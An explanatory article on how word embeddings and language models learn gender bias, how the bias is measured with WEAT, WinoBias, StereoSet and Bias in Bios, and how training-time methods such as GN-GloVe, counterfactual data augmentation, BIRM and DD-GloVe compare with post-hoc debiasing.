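# Training word embeddings and language models to be free of social bias from the start

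## What is social bias in a language representation, and how is it measured?

A word embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word. A learning algorithm sets the numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Programs for web search or document sorting can then treat closeness between vectors as closeness in meaning. Language models, which predict missing or upcoming words, learn related vectors. Both learn social bias, along with grammar and facts, from very large collections of human writing. Social bias here means a learned association between a social group and a trait, role or judgement that can lead to misrepresentation or unequal treatment.

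Adding and subtracting word vectors can solve analogies. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". In a well-known example of bias, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) reported that the same arithmetic starting from "computer programmer" led to "homemaker" in a popular embedding of Google News text.

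Most remedies are forms of post-hoc debiasing, which alters a model's vectors or weights after training. Training-time debiasing changes the objective, text or settings of training so that the model does not learn the bias. Comparing the two requires knowing where biased associations come from and what the usual tests detect. Most of those tests treat gender as binary and use English, so they support few conclusions about other groups and languages.

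### From word counts to vectors

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, start from a table of counts, in which $X_{ij}$ is the number of times word *j* occurs near word *i* in the training text. Their example is "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of 6 billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam". For "gas" the ratio was 0.085, and for "water", which goes with both, it was 1.36. Such ratios carry meaning that raw counts obscure, and the GloVe objective makes differences between vectors reproduce them:

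$$J = \sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\,(w_i \cdot \tilde{w}_j + b_i + \tilde{b}_j - \log X_{ij})^2$$

Here $w_i$ is the vector of word *i*, $\tilde{w}_j$ is a second vector for word *j* as a context word, and the *b* terms are offsets for each word. The weight *f* is zero for pairs that never co-occur and rises to 1 for pairs that co-occur 100 times or more, which limits the influence of both rare, chance co-occurrences and very common pairs. Training adjusts the vectors to minimize *J*.

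The other common method, the skip-gram model of the word2vec software, does not build the table. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, move a window along the text and adjust each word's vector until it predicts the neighbouring words well. To save computation they use negative sampling, in which the algorithm only has to distinguish a real neighbour from a few words drawn at random (two to five are enough for a large corpus). Skip-gram is still similar to GloVe, since Pennington and colleagues showed that grouping identical word pairs turns its objective into a sum over the same counts $X_{ij}$.

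Neither objective has a term that separates "solid" near "ice" from "she" near "nurse", so training fits a stereotype that shows up in the counts like any other pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", since writers tend to leave out what readers would assume, yet the vector for "nurse" lies closer to "female". The vector reflects all the contexts a word appears in, so deleting one phrase from the text would not remove the association.

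### Language models, pretraining and fine-tuning

GloVe and word2vec give each word the same vector in every sentence. A language model computes a new vector for each occurrence, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". Masked language models learn to do this by filling gaps. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, hid most of them, and trained the model to recover them from the text on both sides. Next-word models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, predict each word from only the text to its left, which also lets them write.

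BERT is trained in two stages. Pretraining is general training on a large body of text. Fine-tuning then adds a small output layer and updates all the weights using labelled data for a particular task. Fine-tuning is quick. Starting from the pretrained model, replicating each result in the BERT paper takes at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's machine-learning processors. Many systems can therefore be built from one pretrained model, which makes it attractive to remove a bias from that model. But fine-tuning can change every weight, so the removal may not last.

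### The gender direction, direct bias and indirect bias

Subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" gives a vector that points along what researchers call the gender direction. A word's projection onto this direction is how far its vector extends along it. When all vectors have length 1, the projection is the cosine of the angle between the word's vector and the gender direction. It is zero for a word equally close to "he" and "she", and further from zero the more the word leans towards one of them. In the Google News embedding, the occupations farthest towards "she" included "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", while "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" lay farthest towards "he".

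A single pair is a shaky basis, because "man" is also an exclamation and a verb. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, among them "daughter" and "son", and computed the line along which the ten differences vary most. They call this line *g*. They then defined direct bias, the association of neutral words with explicitly gendered ones, as an average over a set *N* of words that ought to be neutral:

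$$\text{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w \in N} |\cos(w, g)|^c$$

The exponent *c* sets how strict the measure is. At *c* = 0, any overlap with *g*, however slight, counts in full. At *c* = 1, the score is the average size of the projection onto *g*, which was 0.08 for 327 occupation words. *N* excludes words such as "queen" that are female by definition. The projections correlated moderately with US crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is, with a rank correlation of 0.51.

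Indirect bias is an association among neutral words that share a stereotype. For example, "receptionist" lay much closer to "softball" than to "football", although neither sport is related to the job. To estimate how much of such a similarity comes from gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues remove the part of each vector that lies along *g*, rescale the remainder to length 1, and compute the fraction of the original similarity that is lost. This fraction was 67% for "softball" and "receptionist". It was −1% for "softball" and "pitcher", as one would hope for two words from the same game. However, the calculation attributes to gender only what lies along *g*, so it misses any part of a stereotype that lies in other dimensions.

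### The Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists measure implicit associations in people with the Implicit Association Test, which times how fast a subject sorts words into paired categories. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted it to vectors as the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. The test takes two sets of target words, *X* and *Y* (say, technical and caring occupations), and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B* (say, male and female words). The association of one word *w* with the attributes is

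$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

and the effect size compares the two target sets, in units of the spread of all the target words:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\,s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w \in X \cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

Take four occupations, with invented cosines:

| Target word | Mean cosine with "he", "man" | Mean cosine with "she", "woman" | *s* |
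|---|---|---|---|
| engineer (*X*) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| mechanic (*X*) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| librarian (*Y*) | 0.27 | 0.37 | −0.10 |
| nurse (*Y*) | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.20 |

The means of *s* are 0.15 for *X* and −0.15 for *Y*, a difference of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four values is about 0.158, so *d* is about 1.90, close to the maximum of 2. A separate permutation test measures how often a random regrouping of the target words would separate the sets at least as well. Four words can be split into two labelled pairs in only six ways, so even this very stereotyped arrangement has a one in six chance of arising at random. The gender tests in the original study use eight words in each set, which allows 12,870 splits.

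The effect size *d* measures how cleanly the two sets separate, not how strong the associations are. If every *s* in the table were divided by ten, *d* would still be 1.90, because the spread would shrink along with the difference. A debiasing method could therefore weaken a stereotype a great deal without lowering *d*.

Caliskan and colleagues ran the WEAT on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text and reproduced a range of human results, from a harmless preference for flowers over insects to associations with race and gender. Male names were associated with career words and female names with family words, with an effect size of 1.81. The effect size was 0.72 among 38,797 people who took the human test online, but the two figures are not comparable because the WEAT's "subjects" are words. In a related analysis, the gender association of 50 occupation words had a 0.90 correlation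 with the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States. The vectors therefore reflected real employment patterns as well as the stereotype, which is part of why Narayanan, in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, opposed trying to "sanitize or eliminate" such biases.

The full WEAT collection has ten tests, and *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) extends it to other languages. WEAT suits embeddings in which each word has a fixed vector. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) describes a variant by Kurita and colleagues for language models, where a word's vector changes with the sentence. This variant places the target and attribute words in sentence templates.

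### Measuring bias in what a system does

WEAT and direct bias are intrinsic measures: they examine a model's vectors or word predictions before anyone gives it a task. StereoSet is an intrinsic test built for language models. As *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2023) describes its gender portion, each of 765 sentences has a gap and three possible completions, one stereotypical, one anti-stereotypical and one meaningless. The language modelling score *lms* is the percentage of sentences where the model prefers the meaningful completion over the meaningless one, and the stereotype score *ss* is the percentage where it prefers the stereotype over its opposite. The two combine into

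$$\text{icat} = lms \cdot \min(ss,\,100 - ss)/50$$

A model with an *lms* of 90 and an *ss* of 60 gets a combined score of 72. Combining the two measures prevents a model from scoring well by choosing at random, which gives a perfectly balanced *ss* but a poor *lms*.

Extrinsic measures test how a system behaves on a task, for example whether it makes more errors for one group than for another. Researchers disagree about whether intrinsic scores predict extrinsic ones.

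Coreference resolution, working out which words refer to the same person, is a common extrinsic test. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences built around 40 occupations. In the harder type of sentence, such as "The lawyer thanked the secretary because she had found the missing file", linking "she" to the secretary requires knowledge of the world. This sentence is pro-stereotyped because 95% of US secretaries were women in the labour statistics that the researchers used. Replacing "she" with "he" makes it anti-stereotyped without changing the right answer. In the easier type, such as "The secretary called the lawyer and thanked him for the advice", grammar alone is enough to identify whom the pronoun refers to.

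A system passes if it does equally well on pro- and anti-stereotyped sentences of both types. All three systems that Zhao and colleagues tested failed, scoring an average of 21.1 F1 points lower on anti-stereotyped sentences. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the system's links that are correct with the share of all correct links that it finds. On the harder development sentences, a neural system scored 76.0 on pro-stereotyped sentences and 49.4 on anti-stereotyped ones.

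These sentences are hand-written and deliberately difficult. When the same researchers swapped the genders in ordinary text, the neural system's score barely changed, from 66.4 to 65.9, which suggests that it relied on gender mainly when it lacked other clues. *The Knowref Coreference Corpus* (2018) makes a related point in favour of its own, larger set of naturally occurring passages. Zhao and colleagues also note that WinoBias can show that a system is biased but not that it is free of bias. Winogender, a similar set published the same year by Rudinger and colleagues, names one occupation per sentence instead of two and includes gender-neutral pronouns.

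Occupation classification comes nearer to a decision about a real person. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 online biographies in 28 occupations, removed the opening sentence that names the job, and trained classifiers to guess it from the rest. For each occupation they computed the true positive rate, which is the share of people in the job whom the classifier places correctly, and took the difference between the genders:

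$$\text{Gap}_{\text{female},y} = \text{TPR}_{\text{female},y} - \text{TPR}_{\text{male},y}$$

Suppose that 20 of 100 surgeons are women, and that a classifier recognises 60% of the women and 80% of the men. It finds 12 women and 64 men, so a recruiter who relies on it sees a pool that is 16% female instead of 20%. De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that the underrepresented gender's share always shrinks in this way when that gender also has the lower true positive rate. In their data, the gaps in true positive rate had a correlation of 0.86 with the existing gender imbalance for the classifier that used word embeddings. Deleting first names, pronouns and titles lowered the correlation only to 0.71, so other words in the biographies also indicated gender.

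Later studies often report that correlation as the single Bias-in-Bios score. It shares a weakness with the WEAT effect size, because a classifier with tiny gaps can have the same correlation as one with large gaps. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) therefore also adds up the gaps and measures differences in false positives and precision.

Tests of toxicity detectors look for bias beyond binary gender. A toxicity detector flags abusive comments, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless comments it flags by mistake. Earlier work cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found disproportionately high false positive rates for words like "gay" and "homosexual". An ordinary sentence about being gay may therefore be taken down, so testers compare the false positive rates on harmless comments that mention different groups.

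### The standard of comparison: neutralise and equalise

Training-time methods have to improve on a simple procedure that needs no retraining. Bolukbasi and colleagues first found the gender direction *g* from their ten word pairs. They then listed the words that are gendered by definition, taking 218 from dictionary definitions and using a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 in a vocabulary of 3 million. They treated every other word as neutral.

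To neutralise a word, they subtract its projection on *g* and stretch the remainder back to length 1:

$$w := \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\|w - (w \cdot g)\,g\|}$$

"Nurse" now leans neither way along *g*, but "babysit" could still be closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", or the reverse, because the two words also differ in ways other than gender. The procedure equalises such a pair by giving both words the same average vector outside the gender direction and placing them at equal distances on either side of the midpoint along it. "Babysit" is then equally close to both. Equalising also removes some real distinctions, such as the fact that "grandfather", unlike "grandmother", is used as a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation".

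Before the treatment, a majority of crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 "she"–"he" analogies to be stereotyped. Afterwards, the figure was 6%. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed, so the method removes the gender direction with little damage to the embedding.

Neutralising also removes exactly what the method's own measure, direct bias, detects. The treated words therefore score zero by construction, which is no evidence that the stereotype has gone. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked at the words' neighbours. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias and had an algorithm sort the treated vectors into two clusters. The clusters still matched the words' original gender lean with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before treatment. "Nurse" had moved away from openly feminine words but stayed close to "receptionist",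 "caregiver" and "teacher". Direct bias had fallen while much of the indirect bias remained, so a training-time method has to reduce indirect bias further to justify the extra effort.

### Where training can change

The training objective is the most direct place to intervene. A developer can penalise unwanted associations as they form by adding a term to the GloVe sum or to a language model's prediction loss. GN-GloVe, a gender-neutral version of GloVe that Gonen and Goldberg also examined, pushes gender information into the last number of each vector so that users can drop that number. The designer must still define bias in advance, and a poor definition does the same harm here as in a post-hoc method.

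Developers can reduce bias by changing the training text while keeping the training objective the same. In counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), a program adds copies of the training sentences with the gendered words swapped, so that "the woman cleaned the kitchen" also appears as "the man cleaned the kitchen". Zhao and colleagues retrained their neural coreference system on the original and swapped text together, anonymised the names and gave the system word vectors that had been debiased after training. On the harder WinoBias test sentences, the gap fell from 27.2 points to 2.1. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) worry that duplicated text has unnatural statistics, since almost every word occurs an even number of times. They propose counterfactual data substitution (CDS), which swaps the words in a random half of the documents instead of adding copies.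 They prefer editing text to projection because editing requires fewer assumptions about the form bias takes in the vectors. Developers can also delete biased or toxic passages before training starts.

Training settings are numbers that a developer fixes before training, such as the length of the vectors or the width of the context window. Even settings that look neutral affect which regularities the model can learn. Word2vec randomly discards occurrences of frequent words to save time. At the threshold Mikolov and colleagues typically use, a word that makes up one in every thousand words loses 90% of its occurrences. "He" and "she" are among the most common words in English, so this setting, though meant for speed, also affects how much evidence about gender the vectors are trained on.

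## Can word vectors be trained to be gender-neutral by changing the training objective?

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) designed GN-GloVe, a gender-neutral version of GloVe that adds penalties for gender information to the GloVe objective. In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, they compared it with the neutralise-and-equalise procedure of Bolukbasi and colleagues.

"Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings" identifies two problems with removing gender from word vectors after training. The procedure relies on a classifier to separate gendered words from neutral ones, so a stereotyped word that the classifier wrongly labels as gendered keeps its bias. It also deletes gender information that some fields, such as medicine, need. The paper's method, GN-GloVe, instead puts gender information in a fixed part of each vector, which users can keep or discard.

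### How GN-GloVe separates gender from the rest of a vector

Each word vector has two parts:

$$w = [\,w^{(a)};\, w^{(g)}\,]$$

The part $w^{(g)}$ is meant to hold gender information, and $w^{(a)}$ everything else. Zhao and colleagues used a single number for gender, so the other 299 numbers in a 300-number vector should be neutral. Before training, they used WordNet, a lexical database with definitions, to divide the vocabulary into words that are male by definition ($\Omega_M$), female by definition ($\Omega_F$) or neutral ($\Omega_N$). *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2019) later reused the two gendered lists, which have 223 words each.

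Training then minimises a sum of three terms:

$$J = J_G + \lambda_d J_D + \lambda_e J_E$$

The constants $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_e$ set the weights of the two penalties. Zhao and colleagues used 0.8 for both, and the exact values mattered little in early trials.

$J_G$ is the ordinary GloVe objective, the weighted sum of squared errors given earlier, computed on the whole vector.

$J_D$ drives the gender numbers of male and female words apart. The version behind most of the results is

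$$J_D^{L1} = -\Big\|\sum_{w \in \Omega_M} w^{(g)} - \sum_{w \in \Omega_F} w^{(g)}\Big\|_1$$

Suppose there are two male words with a gender number of 0.5 and two female words with −0.5. The sums are 1 and −1, so the term equals −2. Moving the words out to 1 and −1 lowers it to −4, which is an improvement because training seeks the lowest total. Nothing in the term itself would stop the numbers from growing for ever, and Zhao and colleagues avoid numerical trouble by keeping every number in a vector between −1 and 1. An alternative version gives the two groups explicit targets, 1 for male words and −1 for female ones. With a single gender number per word, it comes to

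$$J_D^{L2} = \sum_{w \in \Omega_M} (w^{(g)} - 1)^2 + \sum_{w \in \Omega_F} (w^{(g)} + 1)^2$$

$J_E$ keeps gender out of the rest of the vector. It penalises any neutral word whose $w^{(a)}$ extends along the gender direction $v_g$, which is the average difference between the male word *m* and the female word *f* over a predefined set *P* of pairs:

$$J_E = \sum_{w \in \Omega_N} (v_g \cdot w^{(a)})^2, \qquad v_g = \text{mean}_{(m,\,f) \in P}\,(m^{(a)} - f^{(a)})$$

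A post-hoc method can measure the gender direction, $v_g$, once, because it works on finished vectors. During training the vectors keep changing, and so does the direction. The program therefore re-estimates $v_g$ at the start of every epoch (a full pass through the co-occurrence data) and holds it fixed until the next one. If $v_g$ were updated continuously, each small change to "he" or "she" would alter the penalty on every neutral word, and the calculation would be much slower. Because it is held fixed, $v_g$ is slightly out of date by the end of each epoch.

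Training balances $J_E$ against $J_G$, so a neutral word can keep some of its gender projection if that improves the fit to the text. The penalty also covers only the words in $\Omega_N$. Kaneko and Bollegala point out that GN-GloVe does not debias the words in its gendered lists, so a stereotyped word placed there by mistake keeps its bias. The method needs no classifier, but somebody still has to sort the vocabulary correctly.

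### GN-GloVe against GloVe and the post-hoc method

Zhao and colleagues trained GloVe and GN-GloVe on a 2017 copy of English Wikipedia. They also applied the post-hoc procedure to the GloVe vectors and called the result Hard-GloVe.

| Measure | GloVe | GN-GloVe | Hard-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average projection of occupations on "he" − "she" | 0.080 | 0.052 | 0.019 |
| SemBias, correct answers | 80.2% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
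| SemBias, pairs unseen in training | 57.5% | 75% | 25% |
| Google analogies, accuracy | 70.8% | 68.9% | 70.8% |
| WinoBias gap, in F1 points | 30.2 | 20.5 | 15.7 |
| WinoBias gap without the gender number | – | 16.1 | – |

On projection, the measure both methods target, GN-GloVe lowered the bias by 35% and the post-hoc method by 76%. That is unsurprising, since one method penalises the projection and the other subtracts it. (Hard-GloVe probably falls short of zero because it removes a line computed from ten word pairs, while the test uses only "he" and "she".)

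Zhao and colleagues argued that GN-GloVe makes up for this by distinguishing real gender differences from stereotyped ones, and they built the SemBias test to check. Each of its 440 questions offers four word pairs, such as "waiter"–"waitress", "doctor"–"nurse", "dog"–"cat" and "cup"–"lid", and the program picks the pair whose vector difference best matches "he" minus "she". Here, "waiter"–"waitress" is the correct answer and "doctor"–"nurse" is the stereotype. GN-GloVe answered 97.7% of the questions correctly and chose the stereotype in 1.4%, while GloVe chose the stereotype in 10.9%.

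However, 20 of the 22 correct pairs were among the words that $J_D$ pushes apart during training, so most of the test uses pairs that GN-GloVe was trained to separate. Only 40 questions use the other two pairs. GN-GloVe was still ahead on those, but it picked the stereotype only two fewer times than plain GloVe (6 versus 8). It is unclear how often Hard-GloVe picked the stereotype, because Zhao and colleagues report 27.5% stereotyped answers and 47.5% unrelated ones, while Kaneko and Bollegala report the two figures swapped.

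The extra terms did little damage to the embedding's overall quality. Analogy scores fell by about two points on both standard sets. GN-GloVe matched human ratings slightly better than GloVe did on five of six word-similarity datasets, and the version with explicit targets was better on all six.

The WinoBias result is more informative because it comes from a working coreference system, which makes it the measure closest to real use. Zhao and colleagues trained the same neural system with each embedding and scored it on the harder type of sentence. With plain GloVe, it scored 76.2 on pro-stereotyped sentences and 46.0 on anti-stereotyped ones. GN-GloVe cut the gap from 30.2 points to 20.5, and dropping the gender number cut it to 16.1. The post-hoc method, which needs no retraining, cut it to 15.7, about the same as the best GN-GloVe result.

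Later researchers repeated the comparison and got quite different numbers. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, used the GN-GloVe vectors that Zhao and colleagues had released. Du and Joseph (2020), in *MDR Cluster-Debias*, and An, Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Learning Bias-reduced Word Embeddings Using Dictionary Definitions*, trained their own.

| WinoBias gap reported by | GloVe | GN-GloVe | GN-GloVe without gender number | Hard-GloVe |
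|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 30.2 | 20.5 | 16.1 | 15.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | 29.0 | 12.0 | 10.2 | 19.7 |
| Du and Joseph | 20.5 | 15.9 | – | 14.4 |
| An and colleagues | 11.1 | 3.9 | – | – |

Du and Joseph do not separate the two types of WinoBias sentence; the other rows are for the harder type. GN-GloVe reduced the gap in all four studies, by 22% to 65%. It beat the post-hoc method in some studies but not in others. Each study reports a single figure per embedding, without the spread over repeated training runs, so a difference of a few points between two methods may be chance.

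### Tests for hidden bias

Projection and SemBias both measure bias along the line between "he" and "she", which is also where GN-GloVe tries to remove it. Gonen and Goldberg thought it was right to intervene during training, but that GN-GloVe defined bias too narrowly. They looked for bias in the relations among neutral words, comparing the released GN-GloVe vectors with plain GloVe vectors trained on the same text. They took the 50,000 most frequent words and removed those with capitals, digits or punctuation and those that are gendered by definition, which left 47,698. They used each word's projection in plain GloVe to determine whether it originally leaned male or female.

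The clustering test, which the post-hoc vectors had failed, uses the k-means algorithm to sort the 1,000 most biased words (500 male-biased and 500 female-biased) into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' gender bias with 100% accuracy in plain GloVe and 85.6% in GN-GloVe, where 50% would mean no relation to gender.

Gonen and Goldberg also measured the share of originally male-leaning words among each word's nearest neighbours and correlated it with the word's own original gender lean. The correlation was 0.773 in plain GloVe and 0.736 in GN-GloVe. For a list of professions, it fell from 0.820 to 0.792, so a profession's neighbours predicted its stereotype almost as well in GN-GloVe as in plain GloVe.

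**Classification.** They also trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to predict from each word's vector whether the word originally leaned male or female. The version they used can draw curved boundaries between the classes. They trained it on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the remaining 4,000. Accuracy was 98.65% on plain GloVe and 96.53% on GN-GloVe, or about 54 and 139 mistakes. Harm could arise in a similar way in practice, since a program that learns from past hiring decisions could pick up a preference for male-leaning words in a CV without ever seeing a pronoun.

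The WEAT gives similar results when it uses male and female names, rather than words like "he" and "she", to represent gender. Gonen and Goldberg found that GN-GloVe still associated male names with careers, mathematics and science, and female names with family and the arts, with *p*-values between 0.00008 and 0.0064. Wang and colleagues measured the same associations and found that the effect size for career and family was 1.81 in GloVe and 1.82 in GN-GloVe, while the effect size for mathematics and arts rose from 0.55 to 1.21.

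Gonen and Goldberg also tested vectors debiased after training, but those results can't be soundly compared with the results for GN-GloVe. The post-hoc figures come from word2vec vectors trained on Google News, with a vocabulary of 26,189 words, while the GN-GloVe figures come from GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, with a vocabulary almost twice as large. GN-GloVe looks better on clustering (85.6% against 92.5%) and worse on classification (96.53% against 88.88%), but each figure can only be compared with its own "before" version.

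Wang and colleagues offer a fairer comparison, because they applied the post-hoc method to Wikipedia GloVe vectors and chose the test words from those same vectors. For their largest set of words, clustering accuracy was 99.9% for GN-GloVe and 68.1% for Hard-GloVe, the post-hoc version, so the post-hoc method hid gender considerably better than training did. It also did better on GloVe than on word2vec, where they measured 79.8% accuracy, which is another reason not to compare results across embeddings. Ronchieri and Biagi (2023), in *Comparing Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Word Embedding*, compared several GloVe-based methods, including GN-GloVe. All of them improved on plain GloVe, but none came first in every analysis or removed gender information completely.

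It is also unclear whether the GN-GloVe figures include the gender number. Gonen and Goldberg explain that users can leave it out, but their paper does not state whether they did so in their own tests, so a reader would have to check the code they released with it. Including the number would make a classifier's task easier, because it reflects stereotypes as well as definitions. When Zhao and colleagues plotted it for occupations, "housekeeper" and "doctor" leaned towards different genders.

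The clustering results support the same conclusion whether or not the gender number is included. On their largest word set, Wang and colleagues got 99.9% for GN-GloVe with the gender number and 88.5% without it. On a smaller set of more strongly biased words, they got 99.7% even without it. The supposedly neutral numbers clearly still carry gender information. Gonen and Goldberg's 85.6% is closer to the result without the gender number, but the two teams used different word sets, so the comparison doesn't show whether Gonen and Goldberg included it. Wang and colleagues did not run the classifier test, so there is no similar check on the 96.53% result, which may overstate how much gender information is left in the other 299 numbers.

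### Why removing a direction leaves the clusters in place

Two of GN-GloVe's three terms concern gender, but neither applies to a pair of neutral words. The third term, $J_G$, still fits the vectors for "nurse" and "receptionist" to how often each word occurs near every other word in the vocabulary. Writers use the two words in many of the same contexts, so their counts are similar and their vectors come out similar too. $J_E$ requires only that neither vector extend along $v_g$, and training can satisfy that while the two vectors stay close together.

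Some arithmetic shows how little a single direction matters to the similarity of two neutral words. If both vectors have length 1, and *u* is a gender direction of length 1, then

$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = (w_1 \cdot u)(w_2 \cdot u) + w_1^{\perp} \cdot w_2^{\perp}$$

where $w^{\perp}$ is the part of the vector at right angles to *u*. The average projection of an occupation in plain GloVe was 0.08. For two such words, the first product is 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064. If their cosine was 0.50, then removing the gender direction and stretching the vectors back to length 1 leaves it at 0.497. Even for two words with projections of 0.3, the cosine falls only to 0.45. Gonen and Goldberg put it more briefly: most word pairs keep their previous similarity "almost by definition".

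A toy example with three coordinates illustrates the same point. The first coordinate is gender, from female (negative) to male (positive). The second represents contexts about care and appointments, and the third, contexts about machines. "He" is (1, 0, 0) and "she" is (−1, 0, 0).

| Word | Before | After setting gender to zero |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.8, 0.1) | (0, 0.8, 0.1) |
| receptionist | (−0.5, 0.7, 0.2) | (0, 0.7, 0.2) |
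| engineer | (0.5, 0.2, 0.8) | (0, 0.2, 0.8) |
| mechanic | (0.6, 0.1, 0.7) | (0, 0.1, 0.7) |

The change reduces the cosine between "nurse" and "she" from 0.60 to zero. The cosine between "nurse" and "he" is also zero afterwards, so a test of direct bias detects none. But the cosine between "nurse" and "receptionist" is still 0.99, while the cosine between "nurse" and "engineer" has risen only from −0.06 to 0.36. K-means would put "nurse" and "receptionist" in one cluster and "engineer" and "mechanic" in the other, and anyone who knew the gender stereotype of one word in each cluster could guess the others.

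One objection to the clustering test is that nurses and receptionists do share some duties, so perhaps their vectors ought to be close. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (George, Chew and Needell, 2023) argues more generally that a word's stereotype is partly predictable from its legitimate meaning, so it is unclear how far apart stereotyped words should be, and an accuracy of 50% may be the wrong target. This criticism is fair, and it means that 85.6% doesn't measure how much bias remains. But GN-GloVe's vectors are still biased, because legitimate meaning doesn't explain all of the similarity between them.

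George and colleagues give the example of "handsome", "sentimental" and "engineer". Writers mostly use "handsome" for men and "sentimental" for women, and most of the engineers they write about are men. "Handsome" will therefore appear near "engineer" more often than "sentimental" does, even if nobody believes that engineers are more handsome than sentimental. Equalising "he" and "she" does not correct this, because the excess is in how often "handsome" and "engineer" appear together, including in sentences without a pronoun.

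Their remedy, Biased Indirect Relationship Modification (BIRM), changes those counts before GloVe is fitted to them. Suppose that writers call male engineers handsome three times as often as female ones, and that two thirds of the engineers in the text are men. If *p* is the rate for women, the overall rate is ⅔ × 3*p* + ⅓ × *p* = 7*p*/3. With equal numbers of men and women it would be ½ × 3*p* + ½ × *p* = 2*p*. BIRM would therefore multiply the co-occurrence of "handsome" and "engineer" by 6/7. The general formula, for a word *a* near a word *b* that ought to be neutral, is

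$$P(a, b') \approx \sum_{x} P(a \mid b, s = x)\,P(s = x)\,P(b)$$

where *b′* is an imaginary unbiased version of *b*, and *s* records whether the surrounding words lean male, female or neither. In tests on GloVe, BIRM weakened some of these indirect stereotypes at a small cost to the general quality of the vectors. It comes close to editing the text itself, and it changes what $J_G$ has to fit, which GN-GloVe never does.

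Other researchers have blamed the choice of direction. Wang and colleagues found that the gender direction depends on how common the words in each pair are. When they doubled the number of sentences containing "boy" and retrained GloVe, the difference between the "boy" and "girl" vectors changed in length by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman". Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, concluded from experiments that bias in fixed word vectors comes mainly from stereotypical names, not words like "he" and "she". If so, a direction computed from pairs such as "he" and "she" would miss much of the bias, which fits GN-GloVe's poor results on the name-based WEAT.

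Du and Joseph tested whether removing a better direction would help. They took the 1,000 nearest neighbours of "he" and of "she", found the line along which these 2,000 words vary most, and removed that line from finished GloVe vectors. Clustering accuracy dropped to 53%, close to chance. Removing a single direction can therefore break up the clusters if it is the direction that separates them. In the toy example, that would mean also removing the contrast between care and machines, which would make the vectors for "nurse" and "mechanic" indistinguishable. The classifier still recovered gender with 80% accuracy from the vectors that k-means could not sort. Du and Joseph suspect that the remaining information lies along curved surfaces in the vector space, which a method that removes straight lines cannot reach.

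### Dictionary definitions as a neutral reference: DD-GloVe

DD-GloVe, which An and colleagues introduced in 2022, also trains GloVe from scratch with extra terms in the training objective, but it uses dictionary definitions as its standard of neutrality. They checked the definitions of 40 gender-stereotyped occupations and found gendered words in only one. Of 379 gender-specific words, such as "countrywoman", 327 had a gendered word in their definition. Definitions are therefore a good guide to whether a word's vector should carry gender, and using them means nobody has to sort the vocabulary by hand.

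For each word *w* with an entry in the Oxford online dictionary, the program averages the current vectors of the words in the definition. The result, *s*(*w*), is the word's definition vector. Training from scratch matters here. An earlier post-hoc method by Kaneko and Bollegala computed definition vectors from finished embeddings, where the words of a definition already carry bias. At the start of training all vectors are random, so the definition vectors have no meaningful bias, and the extra terms can correct them as they develop. The full objective is

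$$J = J_{G\text{-}bias} + \beta J_{ortho} + \gamma J_{proj} + \lambda J_{def}$$

The orthogonal loss penalises whatever is in a word's vector but not in its definition:

$$J_{ortho}(w) = (\phi \cdot w)^2, \qquad \phi = w - \frac{w \cdot s(w)}{s(w) \cdot s(w)}\,s(w)$$

It is not specific to gender, so it can also reduce biases that the developers did not think of. The projection loss is specific. With *g* as the gender direction, it penalises any difference between the gender projection of the word and that of its definition:

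$$J_{proj}(w) = \Big\|\frac{w \cdot g}{g \cdot g}\,g - \frac{s(w) \cdot g}{g \cdot g}\,g\Big\|_1$$

"Nurse" has a neutral definition and should end up near zero, while "waitress" can keep its gender. If a word has no entry, the program treats it as neutral. The definition loss, $J_{def}(w) = \|w - s(w)\|_1$, pulls each word's vector towards its definition, mainly so that the vector captures the word's meaning better.

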